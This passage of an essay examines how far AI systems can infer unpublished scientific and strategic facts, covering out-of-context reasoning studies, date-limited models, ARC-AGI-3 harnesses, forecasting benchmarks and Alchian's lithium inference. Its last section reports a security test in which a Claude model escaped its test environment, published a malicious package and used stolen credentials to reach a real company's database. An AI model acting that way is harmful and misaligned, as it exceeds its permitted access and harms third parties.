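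2.91 × 10⁻⁵ × 728.3 / 656.5 ≈ 3.23 × 10⁻⁵

Someone who recognizes the problem can solve it with one known value and a little arithmetic. These models are more than a year old, and nobody seems to have published the same test on their successors.

### A city known only by its distances

Language models have done better when they already have a name for the hidden pattern. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) further trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on statements that each gave the distance between a known city and an unnamed one, identified only by a code number. The researchers then asked questions such as which country the unnamed city was in. The models could often identify it as Paris without writing out any reasoning or seeing the distances again.

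The distances were enough to identify the unknown city. Each one places it somewhere on a circle around a known city. Moscow is about 2,500 km from both Paris and London, so its distance alone can't distinguish them. Cairo is about 3,200 km from Paris and 3,500 km from London, so adding its distance separates the two, and a few more distances rule out everywhere else.

Identifying Paris was one of five tasks. In another, models trained only on the results of single coin flips could say whether the coin was biased. In a third, models trained on pairs of input and output numbers could state the function that connected them. The ability was unreliable, particularly with smaller models and complicated patterns, though GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

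*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes a related ability. After training on written descriptions of invented chatbots, GPT-4o could identify which of them had produced some sample replies, though it had never seen a conversation with any of them. The paper also cites research in which models could describe a behaviour they had learned only from examples.

None of these patterns was a new regularity in the sense used here, because the training data contained many examples of each and left out only the explicit statement. This still matters for keeping secrets, since a model may learn a fact even if every document that states it is deleted. But GPT-4 also already knew world geography and the name "Paris", whereas the orbit network had neither the word "force" nor any use for such a word. Picking out a familiar hypothesis seems to be much easier for a model than coming up with one that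 nobody has given it.

### Models trained only on old text

A more demanding test is to train a model on text from before a discovery and see whether it can make that discovery. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The website Mentat describes a variant with special relativity and a cutoff before 1905, and reports Hassabis as saying that current systems "clearly can't" do it.

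Researchers have built several models with such cutoffs. The largest to attract attention is Talkie, which Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained on English text from before 1931. It has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, patents and case law, according to Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026). Machine Heart's *Can a Pre‑1930 Language Model Infer Einstein’s Relativity?* reports that Talkie's makers tested it on later events and on computer programming, which did not exist in 1930, and compared it with a matching model trained on modern text.

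The closest thing to Hassabis's test is Machina Mirabilis, by the independent researcher Michael Hla. AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* explains that he trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model on about 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text, with references to Einstein, relativity and quantum mechanics removed. He then gave it the puzzling experimental results of the period. Mentat reports that the model occasionally had the right idea. At one point it concluded from experiments with light that light must come in separate pieces, much as Einstein argued in 1905. It also explained particles "in terms of steam engines and rivers."

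A failure by such a small model is weak evidence, since a model of that size with modern training would not do original physics either. Comparing it with a modern twin helps explain the failure. If the twin can follow the mathematics of relativity when someone explains it and the old-text model cannot, the difference comes from their training data. If neither can, the experiment was too small to test anything. No one seems to have published an attempt at the 1911 version with a model near the size of today's best, and too little text from before 1911 may survive to train one by current methods.

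A success would be hard to interpret too, because later knowledge gets into old text, for example when publishers add prefaces to reprints or libraries record the wrong dates. Researchers look for leaks by measuring surprise in bits. A phrase to which the model gave a probability of one in eight scores three bits. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measured surprise for 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. For several date-limited models, it began to rise for events around the cutoff and was higher for later ones, as it should be if later knowledge was kept out of the training text.

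But this check is not very specific. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) applied a similar check to a model of classical Chinese with a cutoff of 1840 and to several comparison models. Surprise at later events also rose in models without that cutoff, including one trained on the work the researchers used as a test.

A correct answer about historical events after the cutoff is a sign that later text leaked into the training data. A correct answer about later physics could come from the same kind of leak, or it could be the discovery that the test is meant to detect. A convincing result would therefore need a model that plainly has no information about the First World War and can show the steps that led it to curved space.

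The experimenter can also give away the answer by choosing which results to show the model. Most of what physicists measured around 1900 had nothing to do with relativity, and Einstein had to work out which puzzles belonged together. An experimenter who picks out five important results from, say, 1,000 gives the model up to 43 bits of information, because there are about 8 × 10¹² ways to choose five.

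Even if a model passed, it would have started with far more than the three frames of a falling apple. Physicists in 1911 had the evidence on falling bodies and Mercury's orbit, special relativity, and Einstein's 1907 idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent, and mathematicians had the geometry of curved spaces. The main remaining step, an enormous one, was to put these together. Success would support Yudkowsky's claim that people leave much of their evidence unused, but that evidence would still have come from people's experiments.

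### Games without instructions

Unlike these tests, ARC-AGI-3, the latest in the series that Chollet began, lets the model gather information by acting. It puts an agent into a simple game without telling it the rules or the goal. At each step the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and chooses from a set of legal actions. A frame can therefore hold at most 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 bits, and most of it usually repeats the previous frame, so the agent learns mainly by acting and seeing what changes. Its score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people playing for the first time. It gets 100% only if it finishes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

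Leading models were hopeless at this when the test came out in March 2026. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, record a best verified score of 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July. In September GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%, as reported in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With different software around it, it scored 99.9%. The December scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

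| Model | Standard software | Software that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

The standard harness, the software around the model, lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The alternative harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning from one step to the next and condenses it when it gets too long. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the extra points to the harness. This is a good reason to be careful when comparing companies that use different harnesses. But the harness contains no information about the games, so the model still has to work them out itself, and the harness keeps it from forgetting what it has worked out.

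Thinking longer helped far more here than it did with photos. With the standard software, Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. Maximum effort also cost less, about $26,000 compared with $48,000, because Astra needed fewer actions to finish. When the software preserved Astra's reasoning, effort made almost no difference, and every setting from medium up scored above 98%.

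Zeng and colleagues built a harness that makes this kind of learning explicit. The model first decides which parts of the grid are objects and what about them can change. It then writes the game's rules as a program, runs the program on everything that has happened so far, and corrects any rule that predicts wrongly, such as one that moves a block one cell when the block actually moved two. The model then plans its moves inside the program. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together scored about 99% with this method. That score is for the public games, however, and allowed a second attempt at any game where the first had gone badly.

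Astra did something similar without being told to. It wrote down game mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track them. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

This is the best evidence that a model can learn rules its training did not contain, if it can experiment. But the designers restrict the games to very basic knowledge, such as the idea of an object, so each game combines familiar kinds of rule in an unfamiliar way. That greatly narrows the possibilities before the first move. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, was impressed by the symbolic rules but thought the main question was how robust the ability is outside such games.

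### Doubts about AI scientists

Science also involves learning unknown rules by experiment, over years and with no guarantee that a short rule exists. Timothy B. Lee, in *I don’t think we are close to “AI scientists”* (2026), argues that today's agents are badly suited to this. He begins with a test in which he gave ChatGPT nine paragraphs of an unpublished essay he had written in 2012 about a maple syrup theft. ChatGPT named him as the author with some confidence but could not give a specific reason. Lee takes this as a sign that models, like people, know much more than they can put into words.

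People add to that kind of knowledge every day, but Lee argues that a model adds to it only in training, because its parameters stay fixed afterwards. An agent working on a long project has to clear its working memory from time to time and rely on notes, so it loses whatever it cannot put into words. Lee thinks original ideas usually begin as hunches that cannot be put into words, so he expects people to do the deep thinking for at least the next few years.

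He considers the reply that an agent can read and write notes so fast that it gets through hundreds of handovers in the time a person needs for one. He grants that this speed may be enough for some fairly hard problems, but not for work that draws on decades of experience.

The ARC-AGI-3 results support Lee's diagnosis that memory was a large part of the problem, but cast some doubt on his suggestion that solving it might require rethinking the design of the models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored about three times as high once two settings let it keep and condense its reasoning. In one game it completed all six levels, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. However, a game is much shorter than a research career, and its rules fit into a page of notes.

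*Connecting the Dots* supports Lee's case in another way. In some tasks, models learned a pattern from extra training but missed it when the same examples were in the prompt, so changing the parameters evidently added something that prompting did not. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the gap may have narrowed since. The finding also suggests a remedy, retraining the agent on each batch of its own experimental results. A lab could do this today, at some cost, if it had enough results to train on.

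Other critics doubt that agents use new observations. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes models that stick to their first answer when the evidence contradicts it. It also quotes the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati saying that it is generally impossible to tell whether a system solved a reasoning problem by reasoning or from memory. That is a good objection to tests with known answers, but it has less force against a theorem that nobody had proved or a game that nobody outside the test had played, because the system could not have memorized the solution. An agent also could not have beaten people at ARC-AGI-3 if it had ignored what happened on the screen.

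Most of the successes so far are on tasks whose results a computer can check. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. The training loop described earlier would probably produce such a gap, because it works best when a program can mark the answers. Lean can check a proof, and a game ends when the player wins, but nothing comparable shows whether a research question is worth asking. The makers of ARC-AGI-3 seem to agree in part. Faisal reports that they plan a successor for early 2027 aimed at an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas rather than the use of known ones.

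Part of the gap may come from measurement, since progress is hard to see where nobody can grade the work. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure progress by asking 6,749 scientists to rate hypotheses that models had generated from puzzles in the scientists' own papers. Reasoning models produced hypotheses as varied as those of human authors, and older models did not. But every model was much less likely than people to propose that an expected effect does not exist, which is a serious fault in a scientist because many expected effects turn out not to exist.

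In the same study, Bao and colleagues trained a small model that predicted the scientists' ratings up to 27% better than the leading models did. The result suggests that developers might narrow the gap by using such a model to train others on questions with no right answer. However, the trained models would learn scientists' preferences, and the scientists in the study preferred probable, familiar hypotheses to novel ones. A model trained on scientists' preferences in 1911 might well have given curved space a low rating.

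Even if a model could judge hypotheses well, someone would still have to test which ones are true. Live Science's *AI may accelerate scientific progress* points out that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, depended on structures that people had already worked out. *Who's working on it*, a post on LessWrong, argues that models depend on data from human scientists until someone connects them to laboratories where they can choose experiments and learn from the results. Agents with that connection would no longer need people to observe for them, but they would need observations just as much. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* predicts that testing will become the new bottleneck in science, as agents come up with ideas faster than laboratories can check them.

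## Whether strategic facts that nobody has published can be inferred

Strategic facts, such as a rival's secret plan or an undisclosed weakness, are harder to infer than scientific ones. Scientists can test an idea in a laboratory, but outsiders often can't check a guess about a secret until it is too late to matter. The people who hold the secret are also trying to mislead them, a problem scientists don't face when they study nature.

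No one seems to have published a test in which a leading model infers real secrets and someone with access to the files checks its answers against them. So the evidence has to come from probability theory, forecasts of public events and a few historical cases.

### Why a secret plan is harder than a photo

PlaNet got its likelihood ratios from 91 million photos with recorded locations, but an analyst who wants to know what a secret weapons programme looks like from outside might have only a few dozen past programmes to study, all of which were eventually discovered. Undiscovered programmes may have left different traces, or hardly any.

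People keeping a strategic fact secret can also change the cues that analysts rely on, whereas the cues in a photo don't change in response to the person studying them. A ministry that learns analysts are counting its lit windows at night can buy curtains, or leave the lights on in an empty building. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies invented an army group in south-east England, using dummy landing craft, fake radio traffic and double agents who reported on its preparations. Germany kept strong forces near Calais for weeks after the landings.

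A photo's location is also fixed from the moment someone takes it, while a plan may not exist yet. If a general will choose between two ports next month, evidence available today can at best show which port she favors. If she plans to decide by coin toss, even the best reasoner can't predict her choice better than chance.

Some undisclosed weaknesses are easier to infer than others. A flaw in a computer program follows from its code, so a system that has the code can find the flaw by computation alone, as it could prove a theorem. But it can't work out that an army is short of shells unless the shortage has left some sign in the information the system has.

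### Five cues and one secret programme

Suppose that one in 1,000 industrial sites of a certain kind hides a secret programme. The odds for any one site start at 1 to 999. An analyst then notices a cue that is 20 times as common at sites with a programme as at sites without one (a likelihood ratio of 20). The odds become 20 to 999, which is a probability of 20/1,019, or about 2%, so the site still almost certainly has no secret programme.

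Five weaker cues can do much better. If each has a ratio of 5 and they are independent, the combined ratio is

5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 3,125

The odds are then 3,125 to 999, a probability of about 76%. The analyst needed about ten bits of evidence to reach even odds, and the five cues supplied 11.6. This arithmetic makes the worrying argument plausible, because a system that reads everything might find five weak cues where a person finds one.

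The calculation is valid only if the cues are independent. If all five come from the same source, they count as one, and the probability is only 0.5%. In 2003 the United States told the United Nations that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The claim rested largely on one informant, codenamed Curveball, whose story had reached Washington in dozens of separate reports. He later admitted that he had made it up.

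Fakes can do even more damage. Suppose each cue appears at half of the sites with a programme and at a tenth of the others, which gives the ratio of 5. All five then appear together at one in 32 real sites and at one in 100,000 innocent ones. Now suppose that the rival fakes all five cues at just 1% of its innocent sites. The combined ratio becomes

(1/32) / 0.01001 ≈ 3.1

and the probability drops to 0.3%. The ratio for any single cue hardly changes, falling from 5 to about 4.6, so an analyst who checked the cues one at a time would not notice the problem. More cues of the same kind would not help much either. Since at least 1% of innocent sites show whatever the rival chooses to fake, the combined ratio can never exceed 100, and the probability can never exceed 9%. An ordinary chemical plant that happens to produce all five cues has the same effect as a decoy.

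The likelihood ratios may also be wrong. An analyst can only learn that a cue appears at half of the real sites from a record of real sites. If four past programmes are known and two of them showed the cue, a 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 7% to 93%. Even if the analyst knows that the cue appears at exactly 10% of innocent sites, its likelihood ratio could be anything from 0.7, which would make it weak evidence against a programme, to 9.3.

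| Assumption | Combined ratio | Probability of a programme |
|---|---|---|
| One cue with a ratio of 20 | 20 | 2% |
| Five independent cues, each with a ratio of 5 | 3,125 | 76% |
| The same five cues, all from one source | 5 | 0.5% |
| The same five cues, faked at 1% of innocent sites | 3.1 | 0.3% |
| Five independent cues whose true ratio is 2 | 32 | 3% |
| Five independent cues whose true ratio is 10 | 100,000 | 99% |

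Greater intelligence would help with some of this. A better reasoner might realize that five reports share a source, or look for cues that are hard to fake, such as how much electricity a site uses. But noticing a shared source would make it less confident, and it still wouldn't know where the programme is. And if there are only four past cases, thinking about them for longer won't add more data.

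### Forecasts of events after training

Apart from the models trained only on old text, the closest thing to a large test of inference beyond the training data is forecasting. The forecaster gives a probability P that something will happen. When the outcome is known, the forecaster gets a Brier score of

(P − Y)²

where Y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

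The easiest way to test a model is to ask about events that are already over, but its training data may contain the answers. Researchers usually check for this by comparing the model's accuracy before and after the date when its training data end. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this check doesn't work. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no answer could have leaked. Four of the five still did better on the earlier questions, because a model's training data are more relevant to events just after the cutoff than to events a year later. Leaked answers would produce the same pattern, and Zhang and Stadie prove that the two causes can never be distinguished by accuracy scores alone.

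They suggest two controls. One is to look for a sudden drop in accuracy exactly at the cutoff, which would suggest memorized answers because legitimate knowledge goes out of date gradually. The other is to compare the model with a similar one whose training ended too early to include the answers. With such controls, they found no significant leakage at the tested dates in five models that had looked suspicious under the usual check.

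Even a faint memory of the answer can distort a model's forecasting score. If a model would have given an event a 40% probability without any memory of it, and the event happened, its Brier score would be 0.36. If a trace of a news story in its training data moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09, which cuts the measured error by three quarters.

Web search can also leak later facts into forecasting tests. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested Google's filter for pages from before a given date on 393 settled questions. Later facts often got through, for example on pages updated since then, and greatly improved the forecasts. *WorldReasoner* (2026) found that models did worse on events after their training cutoff, and that tests that include earlier events can substantially overstate the models' ability.

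The surest control is to ask about the future, because nobody knows the answers when the models submit their forecasts. ForecastBench uses such questions to compare AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets, where people bet on events. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above them on market questions.

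The superforecasters in this comparison made their predictions in 2024, and the Forecasting Research Institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI systems that answered different questions later. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with people who stopped competing two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasting, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute lists the same problem among its own caveats and planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

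A more important problem for judging inference is that everyone saw the market's price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated what a forecaster would score by submitting the price given in the question. Perfect forecasts score 100 on this scale, and always answering 50% scores 50.

| Forecaster on market questions | Score |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
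| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Without the price, the baseline models did hardly better than someone who knew nothing. This result understates what the best systems can do today, because it is a median that includes older models, and the baseline models lacked the research tools that the top systems use. But most of the baseline models' skill evidently came from the price, which reflects what many people had observed and thought about the question. Even when given the price, they would have done better by copying it. Dominus tested 527 entries and found that 442 were significantly worse than the price. None was clearly better after allowing for the number of tests, though Cassi and the superforecasters came close.

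People who run forecasting bots report much greater success. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from July 2026, mentions a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Both findings can be true, because a ForecastBench entry has to answer the questions it gets, while a bettor can look through thousands of small markets and bet only where the price seems wrong. The founder did not expect to repeat the feat, because his AI had already used up the easy opportunities.

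The forecasting website Metaculus runs a more up-to-date comparison, in which ten professional forecasters and the bots answer the same questions in the same season. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. A typical question asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. In the second quarter of 2025, the team of the ten best bots scored 20 points per question below the professionals. In spring 2026, the team scored 1.25 points per question below them on 99 questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

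In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December, Wilson (2026) puts the bot team 0.26 points behind the professionals, a gap too small for such a test to distinguish from a tie. Individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. A larger team of all 274 bots did worse, scoring 12 points below the professionals.

These bots look up current information rather than working from memory. The spring winner ran several news searches and research tools in parallel before each forecast. Their success is therefore evidence that AI systems can combine fresh observations about as well as the best people can, but much weaker evidence that they can forecast well without such observations.

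### Questions with few precedents

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on standard questions, and asks how quickly its performance drops on other kinds. Strategy depends heavily on conditional questions, such as what a rival will do if a country moves its fleet. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought the models had improved since but were still behind the best people.

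Cause and effect is even harder to infer, because a conditional forecast can be accurate even if it gets the cause wrong. If a rival tends to attack when its neighbours put their forces on alert, the alert may have provoked the attack, or the neighbours may have seen the attack coming. Nobody can rerun history to find out, so the institute is testing models on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on many times.

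Forecasters have also done badly on AI itself. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the seven Millennium Problems in mathematics by the end of the year. In November, Alpöge and Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. One such miss could be bad luck, but Alexander describes a pattern of underestimates in a field where each step has few precedents.

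A similar doubt applies to rare political events. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. Their estimates were 1% and 2.2%. Both are low, but the second is more than twice the first, and there is no record of similar treaties to show which is more accurate.

In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They argue that much of the remaining error comes from chance and that people are already close to the limit. In the latest results, bots match human forecasters but don't beat them, which fits this prediction. The results also fit a steady improvement that happens to be passing the human level this year. Alexander can't find a decisive answer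 to their argument, but he expects two more years of results to settle the matter.

Some forecasting questions concern plans that a government would try to conceal. One recent tournament, for example, included a question on whether the United States would attack Iran. So an AI forecaster can already infer something about hidden plans from public news, probably about as much as the best human outsiders can. But it gives only a probability, and governments have long had access to good human outsiders.

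### Twelve thousand facts about each family

A forecaster might try to do better by collecting far more information about each case. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams of researchers tried this approach to predict how people's lives would turn out.

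The data covered 4,242 American families, each with a child born around 2000. Interviewers had questioned parents, teachers and the children, visited homes and given the children tests, producing 12,942 variables about each family from the child's birth to age nine. The teams also received six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families, such as the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They then had to predict the same outcomes for families whose results the organizers had held back.

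The best predictions were poor, with an R² of about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes (1 would be perfect). A simple model did almost as well with just four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the child's birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome, such as how the child was doing at nine.

The method made little difference. For every outcome, even the two most dissimilar submissions were closer to each other than the best one was to the truth. All the teams found the same families hard to predict, usually the ones where something unusual had happened. For evictions, they were wrong mostly about the families who lost their homes. A secret programme is also a rare event, so a model that gives every site a low probability will look accurate overall but miss the sites that have one.

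One explanation is that the data lacked the necessary information. A parent's new job or an illness when the child was 12 may have left no trace in data that stopped at age nine, and then no reasoner could have done much better. The other is that the teams had too few examples to learn subtle patterns, even if the data contained them. They knew the outcomes for only about 2,100 families and had six times as many variables as families. A system already trained on a great deal of other information about families might have found some of these patterns. The challenge took place in 2017, before such systems existed, so its results don't distinguish between these explanations.

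Salganik and colleagues say their result applies only to six outcomes in one study. Predicting what an organization will do could be easier, because organizations have budgets, rules and habits, or harder, because they have opponents. The challenge does show that one can have thousands of facts about a person and still lack information about the fact one wants to know.

### How an economist found the metal in the bomb

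The best-known case on the other side comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that worked for the air force. In the early 1950s, the economist Armen Alchian and his colleagues there wanted to know which material the government was using in its new hydrogen bomb. According to *The stock market speaks* (Newhard, 2014), they asked the physicist Herman Kahn, who said he couldn't tell them, and Alchian replied that he would find out.

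Alchian took a government yearbook from the RAND library and looked up which companies produced each of the likely materials, including lithium, beryllium, thorium and thallium, which he said took about ten minutes. He then asked a stockbroker for the companies' share prices. Most had barely moved, but shares in the Lithium Corporation of America had risen from about $2 to around $10, and lithium was the right material. Alchian wrote this up and passed it round. The head of RAND soon told him to suppress the paper, which is now lost.

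Newhard repeated the exercise with old newspaper prices. The first American test of a lithium-fuelled hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, was on 1 March 1954. Within three weeks the company's shares were up 48%, and they returned 461% over the year. The Dow Jones index rose 2.3% in March. Struby (2024), in *Explosive returns*, confirmed the finding with more rigorous tests, though the results depended somewhat on the comparison period.

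The dates in this story are uncertain. Alchian wrote half a century later that the price had climbed between August and December, before the test, and that he circulated his memo in January. But Newhard found little movement in 1953 and a large rise during 1954. In an earlier interview, Alchian said the episode happened around October, and a rise to around $10 would fit October 1954, seven months after the explosion. The fuel was still secret then, so the inference would still be impressive, but many more people would have known that the government was buying lithium.

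Alchian also needed very little information. Choosing one of four materials takes two bits, whereas finding one secret site among 1,000 takes ten. Suppose, for illustration, that such a jump in price was 20 times as likely for the company whose metal was in the bomb. That is the same ratio as the single cue in the earlier example, where it raised the probability to 2%. Starting from one in four, it gives

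20 / (20 + 3) ≈ 87%

Much of Alchian's inference depended on the shortlist, which came from physics that was already public. *Popular Science* had speculated in 1952 that lithium might go into hydrogen bombs. He inferred the rest from the share price, which had presumably risen because people who knew or suspected something about the government's orders bought the shares. He learned nothing about how to build the bomb, which he could not have inferred from any share price.

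### Secrets that follow familiar patterns

Even so, Alchian's success counts against the view that strategic facts are safe because no training data contain them. He had no past bomb programmes to learn from. To infer a new secret, he only had to know some old regularities: weapons need materials, materials need suppliers, and a supplier's shares rise when it gets large orders.

This argument is a reconstruction, since no published author seems to develop it fully for AI. Most secrets are of familiar kinds. Armies stockpile fuel and blood before they attack, companies hire specialists before they enter a market, and programmers keep making the same few types of mistake. A model trained on text about thousands of organizations has learned which signs tend to go with which plans, even if nobody ever labelled them. It may therefore have far more relevant cases to draw on than the number of past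 secret weapons programmes suggests.

Models also contain a lot of information about particular people. Claude attributed messages by Piper's friend to other members of the same circle, and Opus could often name an author of a new research paper from its title and abstract. A model might use the same kind of information to infer what a secretive laboratory is working on from the names of its hires.

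Someone who knows a field well can infer a secret from the absence of information they would expect to see. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to say so.

These examples show that such inferences are possible, but not how often they succeed. People remember Alchian and Flyorov because they were right. Nobody keeps a list of the analysts who noticed a share price or a silence in the journals and drew the wrong conclusion, and shares in small companies rise fivefold for many reasons. An AI system that searched millions of public traces for signs of secret plans would find many coincidences, and to tell them from real signs it would need the likelihood ratios that are hardest to get. It could learn some of them by making thousands of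 small predictions about companies and governments and waiting to see which came true, but that would mean collecting the missing observations.

The argument for inference is strongest for software. Attackers and defenders often use the same programs, so an attacker can study a copy of what the target runs, test an idea on it thousands of times and see at once whether it works. The code is reliable evidence because the program has to run, and people have published descriptions of a very large number of past flaws to learn from. Finding an undisclosed weakness in widely used software is therefore much more like solving a mathematical problem than like guessing a general's intentions.

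### Looking instead of inferring

The data processing inequality limits what a system can infer from a fixed body of evidence, but a system that can act can gather more evidence. If the plan is in a file, reading it once may reveal more than any number of outside cues.

In some security tests that Anthropic ran in 2026, a Claude model was told to retrieve secret information, called a flag, from a target machine in a fictional scenario. A flag is usually an arbitrary string, so the model couldn't infer it from the scenario and had to break into the machine. Anthropic explained in July that a misunderstanding with the company that built the tests had left them connected to the internet.

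Claude Mythos 5 used the connection to find a free email service, register an account with the public repository that most Python software comes from, and upload a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package. The model then used credentials from one of them to get into the database of a real security company, according to the assessment Anthropic published in September. It had not inferred the database's contents from public traces.

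People have also used AI this way deliberately. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Chinese hackers had used Claude to carry out cyberattacks with little human involvement. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes security specialists who thought the company had understated the human role but accepted that AI probably did 80–90% of the work. Even by the sceptics' account, AI helped the hackers collect secrets faster.

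Observation has drawbacks that inference does not. An intruder can set off an alarm, and a defender who notices the intrusion can change the plan. A computer with no network connection or a conversation in a closed room may be out of reach. Defenders also set up decoy machines filled with false documents, so a stolen file, like a planted cue, has to be judged by how often it would turn up if its story were untrue. A system can also misread what it sees. The Claude models discounted signs that their surroundings were real, but Anthropic's prompts had told them they were in a simulation, so the mistake reflects what they had been told as well as their ability.
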